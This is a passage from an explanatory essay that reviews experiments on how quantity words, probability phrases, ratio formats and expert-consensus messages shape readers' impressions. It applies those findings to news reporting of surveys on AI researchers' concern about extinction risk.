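Poirier and colleagues tested this by giving 75 students the last line of a story, such as one about customers buying organic cat food, and asking them to write the three lines before it. When the last line began with "few", 54.8% of the stories explained why the number was not higher, compared with 29.2% for "a few" and 3.6% for "many". The scoring was partly subjective, and a third rater settled 18% of the cases. But the gap between "a few" and "many" is large, so "a few" apparently sounds like a disappointment some of the time.

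Readers' prior expectations also matter. In another of their experiments, students read that "a few of the juniors" had won places on an advanced course, and then that "the students had really slacked off", which fits only the rejected ones. They read the second sentence faster when the story described an exclusive school with strong applicants (2,149 milliseconds) than when it described a struggling school with weak ones (2,300 milliseconds). By the same reasoning, someone who believes that nearly all AI researchers are alarmed could find "a few researchers are alarmed" reassuring.

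These effects may be weaker in someone skimming headlines. Paterson found that people read a sentence more slowly when it mentioned the group they weren't thinking about, but eye-tracking showed no disruption when they reached the relevant words. Readers seem to work out who "they" are a little later, whereas people writing continuations can take as long as they like. However, *Anaphoric Reference to Quantified Expressions in Swedish* found the same split between positive and negative expressions as in English, and cites similar results for Spanish.

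### What "only" adds

The effect of "only" is less predictable than that of "few". When people continued from "Only a few of the MPs were at the meeting", hardly any wrote about the absent MPs. When they continued from "Only a few of the children ate their ice-cream", two thirds of the continuations were about the children who hadn't. Most people expect children to eat ice cream but have no idea how many MPs to expect at a meeting.

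Paterson tested this explanation on 600 students, each of whom completed one short passage. In one passage, an office party goes to a restaurant, where "only a few of the office staff" either offer to buy the waiter a drink or eat with their mouths closed. A small number is normal in the first case and strange in the second. Across five such passages, 24% of continuations were about the rest of the group when the small number was normal, and 56% when it was strange. When the passage ended with "because they", the figures rose to 60% and 73%.

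"Only" therefore marks a group as small but leaves readers to judge whether that is odd. "Only a third of AI researchers are alarmed" should turn attention to the other two thirds mainly when readers expected more alarm or the writer goes on to explain the figure. Readers with no expectation may keep thinking about the alarmed third.

"Only" also affects what conclusion seems to follow. Paterson describes work by Jarvella and Lundquist (1994), who observed that "John Smith got almost 500 votes" leads naturally to "he is likely to win", while "John Smith got only 500 votes" leads to "he is likely to lose", even though "only 500" is more votes. In their experiments, which used Danish passages about contests such as a beauty competition, nearly everyone drew the predicted conclusion. But the passages contrasted high marks from "almost all" the judges with high marks from "only a few". Because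 those are different amounts, the experiments are weaker support for the effect of wording than the voting example might suggest. A writer could describe the 38% from ESPAI's general question in 2023 as "almost 40%" or as "only 38%".

### "A chance" and "doubtful"

Words for probability work like words for quantity. In a lecture, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) described an early test in which one forecaster said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 and another said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds of the people he asked thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. He then told a different group that the price did reach $20 and asked which forecaster was more right. Two thirds chose the first, whose words suggested a lower probability but pointed towards the event.

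Teigen and his colleague Wibecke Brun (1995) later devised a test of a phrase's *directionality*, meaning whether it draws attention to an event happening or to its not happening. They asked people to complete sentences containing the phrase. "It is possible that our team will win, because..." calls for a reason the team might win, such as a fit striker, while "It is doubtful that our team will win, because..." calls for a reason it might not.

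A researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 10% could therefore say that there is "a chance" of it or that it is "doubtful". Both describe 10% fairly, but "a chance" makes readers think of reasons to worry, while "doubtful" makes them think of reasons not to. *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999) extended the work to decisions, where a phrase can act as an implicit recommendation. For example, telling a patient that there is "a chance" a treatment will help encourages them to try it, while calling its benefit "doubtful" encourages them to refuse.

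Teigen and Brun (2003) found that people rated positive phrases as more optimistic when the outcome was good. For a disaster the effect should reverse, so that "a chance of extinction" sounds gloomier than "extinction is doubtful". But the evidence is mixed on how much it matters whether a phrase is positive or negative. In some experiments, participants treated phrases such as "possible" and "uncertain" mainly as rough probabilities, and this difference seemed to influence them less.

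### "Over", "under" and "up to"

Stating only one limit can also influence how readers interpret a precise number. "More than 50%" and "less than 70%" are both true of 60%, but Hohle and Teigen (2018), in *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance*, found that in climate forecasts the first kind of statement draws listeners' attention to the event happening and the second to its not happening. A forecast of "at least 50%" may also suggest that the probability is rising, and if the event occurs, some listeners may think it a better forecast than an exact 60%.

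Both "over a third" and "under 40%" accurately describe the 38% of researchers. If readers treat shares as they treat probabilities, "over a third" should make the alarmed group seem to be growing, and "under 40%" should make it seem to have fallen short.

Blok (2015) argues in *The semantics and pragmatics of directional numeral modifiers* that "up to", unlike "at most", states a lower limit and only suggests an upper one. It makes sense to say that Peter may choose "up to ten presents, perhaps even more", but "at most ten, perhaps even more" is a contradiction. McNabb, Alexandropoulou and colleagues (2016), in *The likelihood of upper-bound construals among numeral modifiers*, found in English and Greek experiments that people can cancel the upper limit of "up to".

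The wording matters when a survey gives a range, such as the 38% to 51% from ESPAI's 2023 round. "Up to half of AI researchers" fairly describes the top of that range but leaves out the bottom, and some readers may think the true figure could be even higher.

Wording can't always overcome a number that readers find small. "No less than", like "as many as", presents an amount as large. But *Irony as a Test of the Presupposition-Denial Account* recounts that when people continued "No less than 10% of the fans went to the football match. They...", a quarter of them wrote about the fans who stayed away. Ten per cent seemed too few for a football match. "As many as 3% of researchers fear extinction" might similarly make readers think of the other 97%.

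### One share in six wordings

Suppose that a survey finds 34% of AI researchers alarmed. Each of these wordings points to a group and prepares the reader for a different kind of sentence:

| Wording | Group the reader is likely to think about | A natural next sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A few researchers are alarmed." | The alarmed | "They want companies to slow down." |
| "Few researchers are alarmed." | Usually the others | "They think such machines are a long way off." |
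| "Only a third of researchers are alarmed." | The others, if the reader expected more alarm | "Most see more urgent problems." |
| "A third of researchers are alarmed." | The alarmed | "They fear that people could lose control of AI." |
| "Over a third of researchers are alarmed." | The alarmed, perhaps as a growing group | "More may join them as the technology improves." |
| "As many as a third of researchers are alarmed." | The alarmed, as a surprisingly large group | "Governments should listen to them." |

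The opening wording limits what can naturally follow, as swapping the next sentences shows. "Few researchers are alarmed. They want companies to slow down" makes a reader stop to work out who "they" are. "As many as a third are alarmed, so there is little to worry about" sounds like a mistake.

The evidence for the table is uneven. Moxey and Sanford tested "a few" and "few" directly, though both suggest far less than 34%. The row for "only a third" extends Paterson's results for "only a few", and the row for "over a third" extends results about forecasts. The row for "as many as a third" relies on ordinary usage and on the experiment with "no less than".

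### The defence of honest surprise

A journalist accused of slanting a story with "only" could reply that the word is an honest way to say the share was lower than expected, which is part of the news. People also choose words by comparison with expectations when they aren't trying to persuade anyone. Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert (2010) found that whether people call a suspect's guilt "likely" or "not certain" depends on how the probability compares with earlier ones. At 60%, they tend to say "likely" if their estimate has risen from 40% and "not certain" if it has fallen from 80%. The wording gives the listener a clue to the direction of the change, which "60%" alone does not. For reasons like this, *New Perspectives on the Expression of Quantity* argues that words can be more informative than numbers alone.

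"Only" is defensible when the writer has a real comparison in mind and readers can tell what it is. "Only 38%, down from 48% a year earlier" meets both conditions for ESPAI's general question in 2023. Without the 48%, a reader might think that 38% is low compared with other sciences, or that the writer expected a majority. Even with the 48%, "only" suits just the general question, because answers to the direct questions hardly changed.

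The defence fails for Intelligibberish's headline "Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse", which also misreads the result. "Only" implies that 3% is low for a worry in that survey, but even the most common one reached only about 10%.

Another check is to ask what number would have made the writer choose the opposite word. A campaigner who writes "as many as 38%" but would also have written "as many as 15%" settled on the phrase before seeing the result and isn't reporting surprise. The same is true of a company that would call any share below half "only".

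Even a sincere "only" can mislead, because it depends on what the writer thought was normal. Moxey and Sanford (2000) conclude in *Communicating quantities* that the wording of quantities reflects presuppositions and assumed norms. A reader who doesn't know the writer can't tell whether "only" reflects something about AI researchers or about the people the writer knows.

Deleting "only" or "as many as" removes the judgement that a third is small or large, but it doesn't make the sentence neutral. *Perspective in Statements of Quantity, with Implications for Consumer Psychology* found that numbers, like words, create a perspective. When labels gave the percentage of fat, people judged products with more fat to be less healthy, so the label had drawn their attention to the fat. "A third of researchers are alarmed" still draws readers' attention to the alarm.

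## One in three, 33 in 100 or 33%

Even without "only" or "as many as", a share can be written in different *ratio formats*, such as "one in three researchers", "33 in 100 researchers" or "33% of researchers". Experiments, mostly about medical risks, have found that people react to these formats differently.

Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, separate *1-in-X* ratios, such as 1 in 5, from rates per 10, 100 or 1,000, such as 12 in 100. Psychologists also test 1-in-X ratios with both numbers multiplied by the same factor, so that 1 in 3 becomes 13 in 39. Apart from rounding, the formats are equal. "13 in 39" is exactly one in three, while "33%" and "33 in 100" are a third of a percentage point lower.

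### The 1-in-X effect

In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011) asked 63 patients of an Italian maternity ward to imagine they had booked a trip to Kenya. Some read that the risk of catching malaria there was 1 in 200, and others that it was 5 in 1,000. On a seven-point scale, people who read "1 in 200" rated the probability at 3.8 on average and their worry at 5.2, compared with 3.1 and 4.2 for people who read "5 in 1,000". The format changed how likely the disease seemed, but both groups thought it equally severe.

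The effect seems to depend on the "1". When 100 adults read about a pregnant woman's risk of having a child with Down syndrome, "1 in 12" seemed larger than "10 in 120" (7.5 against 6.2 on an 11-point scale). But "3 in 48" and "10 in 160" got almost the same ratings, as did "2 in 5" and "40 in 100" for women's risk of domestic violence in Peru. These last two tests suggest that a smaller bottom number alone doesn't make a ratio seem larger, but with 66 and 87 people, they could have missed a modest effect.

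Later work confirmed the effect but found it to be smaller. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, ran five larger replications, three of which found no statistically significant difference. Pooling these with the original experiments gave an average gap of 0.42 standard deviations across 11 comparisons and 1,131 people, compared with an average of 0.26 for attribute framing.

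These experiments used 1-in-X ratios with X much larger than 3, but Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018) also tested 1 in 3 in *"1-in-X" bias*. They gave 975 people four stories about catching a disease abroad, with risks ranging from 1 in 83 to 1 in 3. In one story, the risk of Lyme disease in Slovakia was written as either "1 in 3" or "13 in 39". Risks seemed larger when written as 1-in-X ratios, and the size of the difference did not vary detectably between stories.

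How people answered mattered more. The gap was 0.63 standard deviations when they answered on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", and only 0.19 when they gave a number. Those who gave numbers overestimated the risk by an average of 6.0 percentage points after a 1-in-X ratio and 3.5 points after the other kind. A newspaper reader who keeps only a vague impression of "one in three" is more like the people who used the verbal scale.

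Few journalists would write "13 in 39", so comparisons with percentages are more useful. In *The Effect of Different Graphical and Numerical Likelihood Formats on Perception*, Oudhoff and Timmermans (2015) had 192 people judge the chances in lotteries on a nine-point scale. Chances given as 1-in-X ratios averaged 4.38, compared with 3.30 for rates per 100 and 3.31 for percentages. People also read the 1-in-X ratios fastest. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a 1-in-X ratio raised the perceived risk by 30 points over a percentage, compared with 11 points for a rate per 100. But the researchers tested no risk above 20%.

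The format can also affect decisions about real money. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, gave 1,039 people £1 each. Each person could give up five to seven pence or enter a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. In six of the eight experiments, the share who entered was 15 to 21 percentage points lower when the chance was written as "1 in 20" rather than "5 in 100". The difference was negligible in the other two, including the one where avoiding the lottery cost seven pence. People apparently stop responding to the format once one option is clearly better.

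### Ignoring the bottom number

Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Denominator neglect* is the tendency to focus on the top number of a ratio and give too little attention to the bottom one. It should make "33 in 100" seem larger than "one in three", because 33 is larger than 1.

Yamagishi (1997) asked people to judge how risky causes of death were, giving the death rates per 100 people in one session and per 10,000 in another, a week apart. Judgments followed the number of deaths, so a cause that killed 1,286 people in 10,000 could seem more dangerous than one that killed 24.14 in 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly. However, Pighin and colleagues point out that Yamagishi mentioned the 100 or 10,000 only at the start of each session, which made it easy to forget.

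In the best-known demonstration, people choose one of two trays and win if they draw a red jelly bean. The small tray has 3 red beans out of 10, and the large one has 30 out of 100. The odds are equal, but people tend to choose the large tray. Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994) found that many did so even when its odds were slightly worse.

The task may explain part of the difference between the two effects. The jelly-bean choosers compare two ratios, while people in most 1-in-X experiments judge only one. A reader usually meets one headline at a time, so the 1-in-X experiments are the better guide to "one in three". But the task doesn't fully explain the difference, because Yamagishi's participants also judged one ratio at a time. The 2023 study by Pighin and colleagues does not settle what determines which effect occurs.

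Denominator neglect matters more when a writer leaves out the bottom number. *Frequency or total number?* (Jie, 2022) found that reporting COVID-19 cases as a total, such as 100,000, could make the risk seem higher than reporting them as a rate with a relatively small bottom number. A bare proportion, such as 0.0001, made the risk seem lowest. By analogy, "about 1,000 AI researchers" may sound like more alarm than "38% of those surveyed", although both describe the same answers to ESPAI's general question in 2023.

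### Frequencies and percentages

"33 in 100" and "33%" state the same share, but the first counts people. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) studied how clinicians judge whether a psychiatric patient will become violent. The patient seemed more dangerous when the risk was given in a statement such as "of every 100 patients, ten are estimated to commit an act of violence" than when it was given as a 10% chance. A common explanation is that the count makes people imagine violent patients, while a percentage stays abstract.

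Other results are less consistent. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* reports that frequencies made side effects seem more likely than percentages did in three of four imaginary cases, and that the gap tended to be wider for more likely side effects. Oudhoff and Timmermans found almost no difference between rates per 100 and percentages (3.30 and 3.31).

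The evidence on understanding is no stronger. For Making Numbers Meaningful, a project on communicating health figures, Ancker and colleagues reviewed 218 findings from 99 articles on whether people could find, remember, compare, classify or calculate with single probabilities. They judged most of the evidence weak or insufficient. On whether people find or recall percentages better than rates, one highly credible finding favoured percentages, one moderately credible finding showed no difference, and two others contradicted each other. The reviewers were more confident that people calculate better with rates when the bottom numbers match. For example, "38 in 100, down from 48 in 100" is easier to calculate with than "19 in 50, down from 12 in 25".

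### From the chance of an event to a share of people

Most of these experiments described the chance of an event, usually a bad and fairly unlikely one, whereas "one in three researchers is alarmed" describes how many people hold an opinion. Whether the results also apply to shares of opinion depends on their cause, which researchers have not settled.

One possible explanation is that a "1" helps readers picture a person. Someone who reads that 1 in 200 travellers catches malaria can imagine being that traveller. Someone who reads that "one in three researchers is alarmed" can picture a worried scientist, but isn't one of the researchers being counted. The wording should therefore still be vivid without making readers fear for themselves, which suggests a weaker effect. It is also unclear whether picturing one worried scientist would make the group seem larger or just more real.

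Small whole numbers may also explain why the wording matters. They help most when the alternative is hard to grasp, as when "1 in 83" replaces "1.2%". They should help less near a third, because most readers recognise 33% as a third. However, "1 in 3" was among the ratios that people overestimated in the 2018 Lyme disease story, which is a reason not to dismiss the effect at this size.

Doubt about the bottom number should matter more for surveys than for medical risks. Few people who read "1 in 200" would suppose that a doctor examined exactly 200 travellers, but "33 in 100 researchers" could sound like a poll of a hundred people. Percentages can also be unclear if the writer doesn't state the group. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design aids for patients, criticises "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" for omitting the group the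 10% refers to. "33% of AI researchers" names a group, but the wrong one if the figure covers only those who answered.

The closest test to use a share of people was about immigration. In *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, Dickson, Espa and colleagues told residents of the Italian city of Trento how the proportion of immigrants had grown between 2001 and 2011. Of those who read that it had risen from 1 per 40 inhabitants to 1 per 15, 76.5% called the increase high or very high, compared with 54.1% of those who read that it had risen from 2.5% to 6.6%. The effect of the format was similar whether or not people viewed immigration favourably.

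This is good evidence that the format matters outside medicine, but it may not apply to shares near a third. People may judge a change by how much the number they see changes. In the Trento figures, the bottom number fell by 25 while the percentage rose by about four. Between a third and a half, the percentage changes more, rising by 17 from 33% to 50%, while the bottom number falls by only 1, from "one in three" to "one in two". For this reason, Dickson and colleagues suggest that the effect could shrink or even reverse above 10%, and they cite an earlier study in which it shrank but did not reverse.

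### Rounding to a third

Even if the whole effect on numerical estimates carried over, it would add only two or three points to the share a reader has in mind. Rounding can move the share further:

| Survey result | Wording | Error in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30%, roughly the share in the Cybernews poll who found a major risk from self-improving AI "very plausible" | "One in three" | +3.3 |
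| 36%, language-processing researchers who agreed that a catastrophe was plausible | "A third" | −2.7 |
| 38%, ESPAI's general question in 2023 | "A third" | −4.7 |
| 41.2%, ESPAI's century version in 2023 | "A third" | −7.9 |
| 41.2%, the same result | "Half" | +8.8 |

A rounding error of three or five points matters more when a survey's margin of error is small. In the Cybernews poll of 103 people, the margin on the 30% would be about nine points either way even with a random sample, so rounding it to "one in three" adds little to the uncertainty. ESPAI's general question had 2,704 answers, which would give a margin of about two points. Rounding its 38% down to a third exceeds that margin and leaves out about 125 alarmed respondents. "More than a third" is accurate and just as easy to read.

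The 1-in-X format makes rounding errors larger because few shares of this size fit it. Its values are 50%, 33.3%, 25% and so on, with a gap of almost 17 points between "one in two" and "one in three". Three of ESPAI's four shares from 2023 lie in that gap. The format causes little rounding error for rare diseases, since 1 in 200 and 1 in 201 are nearly the same risk.

Rounding can also distort a trend. If a survey found 30% one year and 38% the next, a newspaper could print "one in three" both times and hide the rise. On ESPAI's general question, the fall from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023 would become "one in two" to "one in three", a drop of 17 points instead of 10. "Two in five" is closer to 38%, only two points off, and the domestic-violence test suggests that it should not seem larger than "40 in 100".

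### "One in three give at least one in ten"

The full claim, "One in three researchers give extinction at least a one in ten chance", uses the same format for a share of researchers and for a probability.

Some readers may multiply the two numbers, because that is correct for many similar-looking sentences. If one in three travellers catches a disease and one in ten of those needs hospital treatment, then one in 30 travellers needs hospital treatment. The same calculation for the researchers gives a one in 30 chance of extinction, or about 3%, which nobody in the survey was claiming.

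Multiplying a cut-off by the share of respondents who reach it gives the lowest average consistent with that share, because nobody can answer less than zero. For the general question in 2023, the product is 10% × 38% = 3.8%, while the actual average was 9%. For the pooled answers from 2024, it is 5.1%, while the actual average was 18.2%. A reader who takes the product for the researchers' estimate therefore understates it.

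Other readers may merge the two ratios and remember only one. They may turn "one in three" researchers into a one in three chance of extinction, more than three times the cut-off, or a "one in ten" chance into one in ten researchers, about a quarter of the true share. Decrypt made a mistake of this kind with the 2023 results, reporting a 5% chance as 5% of researchers. The aeroplane comparison, in which half the engineers see a 10% chance of a crash, also nests one ratio inside another, but "half" and "10%" at least look different.

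The 1-in-X effect probably matters more for the probability in the sentence than for the share of researchers. Most of the experiments tested the chance of a bad event, and "a one in ten chance of extinction" is that kind of number. When 192 adults read about a pregnant woman's risk of having a child with Down syndrome, Pighin and colleagues found that "1 in 10" averaged 7.4 on an 11-point scale and "10 in 100" averaged 5.6. The gap disappeared when people also saw a picture of the affected and unaffected cases, with ratings of 5.9 and 6.0. Writing ESPAI's cut-off as "one in ten" could therefore make the researchers sound more alarmed than "10%" would. Comparing their average answer to Russian roulette could have the same effect.

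Using a different format for each ratio should reduce both mistakes. In "38 of every 100 researchers who answered put the chance at 10% or more", the first number is clearly a count of people and the second a probability. If matching denominators make calculation easier, different formats may also discourage a calculation readers shouldn't attempt.

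## Experiments on stating expert agreement in numbers and in words

A reader may correctly understand "a third of AI researchers are alarmed" and still not become more worried about AI. Psychologists' tests of how far expert opinion sways the public have mainly been about climate change and vaccination. They use *consensus messages*, such as "97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change", and usually measure the *perceived share* (a person's estimate of how many experts hold the view) and the person's own opinion on the issue.

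### Numbers, phrases and pictures

Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, showed 1,116 American adults a mock news page with an advertisement from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The advertisement stated that "97.5%", "97%", "97 out of 100", "more than 9 out of 10" or "an overwhelming majority" of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. A control group saw an advertisement for a mobile phone. Everyone then estimated, without being able to look back at the page, what percentage of climate scientists had reached that conclusion.

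The control group's average estimate was 63%. People who read "97.5%" averaged 78%, but those who read "an overwhelming majority" averaged 62%, no better than the control group. They were also no surer of their answers, rating their certainty at 46 out of 100, compared with 49 in the control group and 68 among those who read "97.5%".

Myers and colleagues suspect that the phrase is too open to interpretation, much as "many" let Anna and Ben keep their different expectations. They also mention that exact figures may simply stand out more on a busy page. They tested only one phrase, so the experiment is better evidence for using numbers than against using words in general.

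Estimates rose by about six points with each step from the phrase to "more than 9 out of 10", then to 97% and then to 97.5%. Each step made the wording more precise but also raised the number, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Pictures and comparisons did no better than a plain sentence. In *How to communicate the scientific consensus on climate change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2014) disguised an experiment as an opinion poll. They asked 1,104 Americans to estimate how much scientists agree on climate change, before and after seeing a message that gave the figure as 97%. Some people saw the figure in a sentence, some in a pie chart, and the rest beside a comparison, such as whether they would believe engineers if 97% of them thought a bridge was unsafe.

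The plain sentence raised the average estimate by 18 points, the pie chart by 14 and the comparisons by 12, while the control group's estimate didn't change. The difference between the sentence and the pie chart could easily be due to chance, but both worked better than the comparisons. People who saw a comparison also remembered the 97% less accurately.

The unsafe bridge is much like the aeroplane that Harris, Raskin and Harari used to describe the 2022 survey of AI researchers. This result suggests that a vivid comparison may distract readers from the share. But Harris and his co-authors were trying to convey the stakes, which the experiment tested only in passing. None of the messages significantly changed people's worry or their sense that something should be done.

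### How far a stated share moves a reader

These messages all gave a share higher than most people had guessed, so they could hardly show what happens when the stated share is lower. Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, tested both higher and lower shares on 696 psychology students in New Zealand. Students there typically guess that about 80% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Some participants read that the figure was 97% and others that it was 63%, each 17 points from 80%.

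The average guess rose from 79% to 92% after the high figure and fell from 79% to 67% after the low one. In both cases, the students moved most of the way to the number they had read. A simple formula describes this:

new estimate = old guess + *w* × (stated share − old guess)

Here *w* is the fraction of the gap that the reader closes. It is 0 for a reader who ignores the message, 1 for one who adopts the stated share, and 0.75 for one who gives the message three times as much weight as their own guess.

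Dividing the average change by the average gap gives a rough *w* for each experiment. The table includes a second experiment by Myers and colleagues, in which some people had to guess the share before reading it, and a message from Kerr and Wilson about the safety of genetically modified food.

| Experiment | Guess before | Stated share | Guess after | *w* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kerr and Wilson, climate | 79% | 97% | 92% | 0.74 |
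| Kerr and Wilson, climate | 79% | 63% | 67% | 0.72 |
| Kerr and Wilson, modified food | 57% | 97% | 87% | 0.76 |
| Myers and colleagues, guess first | 67% | 97% | 90% | 0.77 |
| van der Linden and colleagues, sentence | 66% | 97% | 84% | 0.58 |
| van der Linden and colleagues, pie chart | 71% | 97% | 85% | 0.55 |
| van der Linden and colleagues, comparisons | 67% | 97% | 79% | 0.39 |

Suppose that *w* is 0.75 and readers learn that one in three AI researchers is alarmed. A reader who had guessed 10% would raise their estimate to 27%, and one who had guessed 60% would lower theirs to 40%.

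If half of an audience guessed 10% and the other half 60%, the average guess would fall from 35% to 33.5% after they read the headline. A researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that the headline had almost no effect, although every reader's guess had moved by at least 17 points.

Something like this happened in Kerr and Wilson's experiment. One group of students read that 63% of food scientists consider genetically modified food safe. Their average guess at this share was 64% both before and after reading it, but the standard deviation fell from 24 points to 9 because high and low guesses had moved toward the stated figure. Kerr and Wilson left this group out of their later analysis because its average hadn't changed, so they did not report whether students who raised their guesses and those who lowered them changed their opinions of the food in opposite directions.

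The formula fits averages better than individuals. In the second experiment by Myers and colleagues, 10% of the people who guessed first lowered their estimate after reading that 97% or more of climate scientists agree, by up to 64 points. Under the formula, an estimate could fall by at most three points, from 100% to 97%. These people may have distrusted the message, misread it or answered carelessly.

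Most values of *w* in the table are probably too high for newspaper readers. Kerr and Wilson had students type in the percentage they had just read and dropped those who got it wrong. Participants also gave all the estimates in the same sitting as they received the message.

Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors in early 2021 and found that 89% trusted the approved Covid vaccines. They then asked 2,101 members of the public to guess that figure. The average guess was 61% and the most common was 50%. A random half of the public sample then saw charts of the doctors' answers. Two weeks later, that half's average estimate was five points higher than the other half's, a difference of less than a fifth of the gap between the average guess and the actual 89%.

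With a *w* of 0.2, the reader who guessed 10% would end at 15%, and the reader who guessed 60% would end at 55%. A single headline about AI researchers may have little remaining effect after two weeks.

### From the perceived share to the reader's own opinion

Changing what people think experts believe is much easier than changing what people believe themselves. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) had 10,527 people read the 97% message, a longer version of it or a control text. The 97% message raised people's estimates of the share of scientists who agree by 0.47 standard deviations, so the average person who read it gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the control group.

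The message raised belief that climate change is real and that humans cause it by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and worry by 0.05. The average reader was more worried than about 52% of the control group, compared with 50% if the message had done nothing. It had no clear effect on support for public action. The samples were mostly graduates who were easy to recruit online, but earlier experiments, mainly American, gave similar results when pooled.

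This pattern roughly matches the *gateway belief model*, in which a higher perceived share leads people to believe in a problem and worry about it, which in turn raises support for action. If each step passes on only part of the change, little of it reaches support for action. In *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus*, Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues (2017) doubt that campaigns to publicise the climate consensus have succeeded, and the lack of an effect on support for action is consistent with their doubts.

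Small experiments can't settle whether a message has effects as weak as those Većkalov and colleagues found. To have a four in five chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 1,600 people in each group, and for 0.05 it needs about 6,400. Van der Linden and colleagues had about 100 per group. Kerr and Wilson had between 122 and 151, and found almost identical belief in climate change among students who read "97%", "63%" or nothing. Neither experiment could have ruled out such small effects.

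Opinions may move more when people start further from the stated share or have thought less about the subject. The 97% message about genetically modified food raised students' estimate of the share by 30 percentage points. Their belief that the food is safe was 0.35 points higher than the control group's on a seven-point scale, or about 0.3 standard deviations. AI catastrophe may be more like modified food than climate change, because fewer people have a long-held opinion about it. That is a guess, and even the effect on students followed a statement of near-unanimity.

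The best evidence that a consensus message can change behaviour comes from research on vaccination. Bartoš and colleagues followed participants for nine months and found that people who had seen the doctors' answers were more likely to get vaccinated, and that the difference lasted. In an earlier American experiment with a fairly small sample (*Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*), a message about medical agreement also improved attitudes to vaccines.

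The evidence is mixed. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports studies from December 2021 in which people who thought more experts agreed were more supportive of vaccination, but the studies gave no evidence that this belief caused their support. By then, vaccines had been widely available for months in many countries and people may have made up their minds, whereas Bartoš and colleagues reached most of their participants before they could get a vaccine.

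The Czech participants were also getting advice about their own health from a group of experts, and could act on it by booking an appointment, whereas someone who learns that a third of AI researchers are alarmed has no similarly obvious way to act.

### When experts disagree

Most of these messages described near-unanimity, but ESPAI found disagreement. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) ran an experiment with 1,000 Americans, varying how much scientific disagreement over an environmental problem they were told about. Mentioning even a small sceptical minority reduced support for policies to address the problem, and support was highest among people who read nothing about the scientific debate.

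Aklin and Urpelainen infer that the public assumes by default that scientists nearly all agree. That is hard to reconcile with Myers and colleagues' control groups, which estimated agreement among climate scientists at only 63% to 67%. Perhaps people don't think about scientific disagreement until someone mentions it or asks for a percentage. If so, a headline that a third of AI researchers are alarmed could reduce concern in readers who had vaguely assumed that "the experts" were worried, by revealing that many are not.

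Johnson (2018), in *"Counting votes" in public responses to scientific disputes*, varied the split between two groups of scientists much more widely. Each of 2,600 Americans read a mock article about a dispute on one of eight topics, such as dietary salt or dark matter. The share of scientists on one side took 13 values from 0% to 100%, including 50%. If readers judge a dispute by which side has the majority, they should see a view held by a third of the scientists as the losing one.

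The split affected how much agreement people thought there was, though only indirectly, and it had less influence on their attitudes to the topic and to science. Johnson describes the effects as low. The 13 splits and eight topics make 104 combinations, with about 25 people in each, so the experiment gives better evidence of a broad trend than of the effect of a particular share, such as a third.

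Readers may also care more about who the experts are than how many are on each side. In *An Audience-Centered Analysis of Cues*, Johnson had Americans rate 22 clues to which group of disagreeing scientists is right. They rated the scientists' experience, credentials and quality of research highest overall. The description "AI researchers" gives readers little information about any of these.

The longer version of the message in the 27-country test added that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change is a crisis. Compared with the 97% message alone, this made people no more worried and no more likely to believe in a crisis. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88% may leave too much visible dissent to be convincing. They also point out that people already guessed about 84% on average. With a gap of four points, even a *w* of 0.75 would move the average estimate by only three points,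 so the result doesn't show that 88% is unpersuasive.

### What readers may already think about AI researchers

Whether "one in three" raises or lowers perceived concern depends on what readers would have guessed. Experiments on other experts offer a rough guide. On average, people guessed that 57% to 64% of food scientists consider genetically modified food safe and that 61% of doctors trust Covid vaccines, and the most common guess about the doctors was half. If people guess similarly about AI researchers, "one in three" would lower the perceived share for a typical reader.

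Headlines without a quantifier could have a similar effect. Haigh and colleagues found that readers take "researchers think" to mean, on average, somewhat more than half of researchers. Readers who got their impression from the headline "Researchers warn of extinction" would then find a third surprisingly low.

Guesses about AI researchers may be lower. Kerr and Wilson's students answered on a slider that started at 50%, which may have pulled their guesses towards the middle. The claim that AI could wipe out humanity is also much more dramatic than the claim that a food or vaccine is safe, so people may expect fewer experts to accept it.

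News coverage could push people's guesses towards half. Bartoš and colleagues suspect that journalists mislead the public about doctors' views by giving equal time to both sides of an argument. On AI catastrophe, though, a debate between one alarmed researcher and one who isn't would fairly reflect the answers to ESPAI's direct questions in 2024, when about half reached the 10% cut-off.

A pollster who wants to compare the public's guess with the survey results has to put the probability cut-off in the question. "What percentage of AI researchers are worried about AI?" and "What percentage of AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly severe?" could get very different answers, and only the second matches something ESPAI measured.

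Asking readers to guess before seeing the answer should make the surprise stronger in either direction. In the second experiment by Myers and colleagues, with 809 participants, people who guessed first gave final estimates seven points higher than people who didn't. The same paper describes a study in which women guessed, on average, that their lifetime risk of breast cancer was 46%, when it was actually 13%. Women who had made a guess saw the 13% as low and felt relieved. A newspaper quiz that asked for a guess before revealing "one in three" might similarly relieve readers who had guessed 60% and worry those who had guessed 10%.

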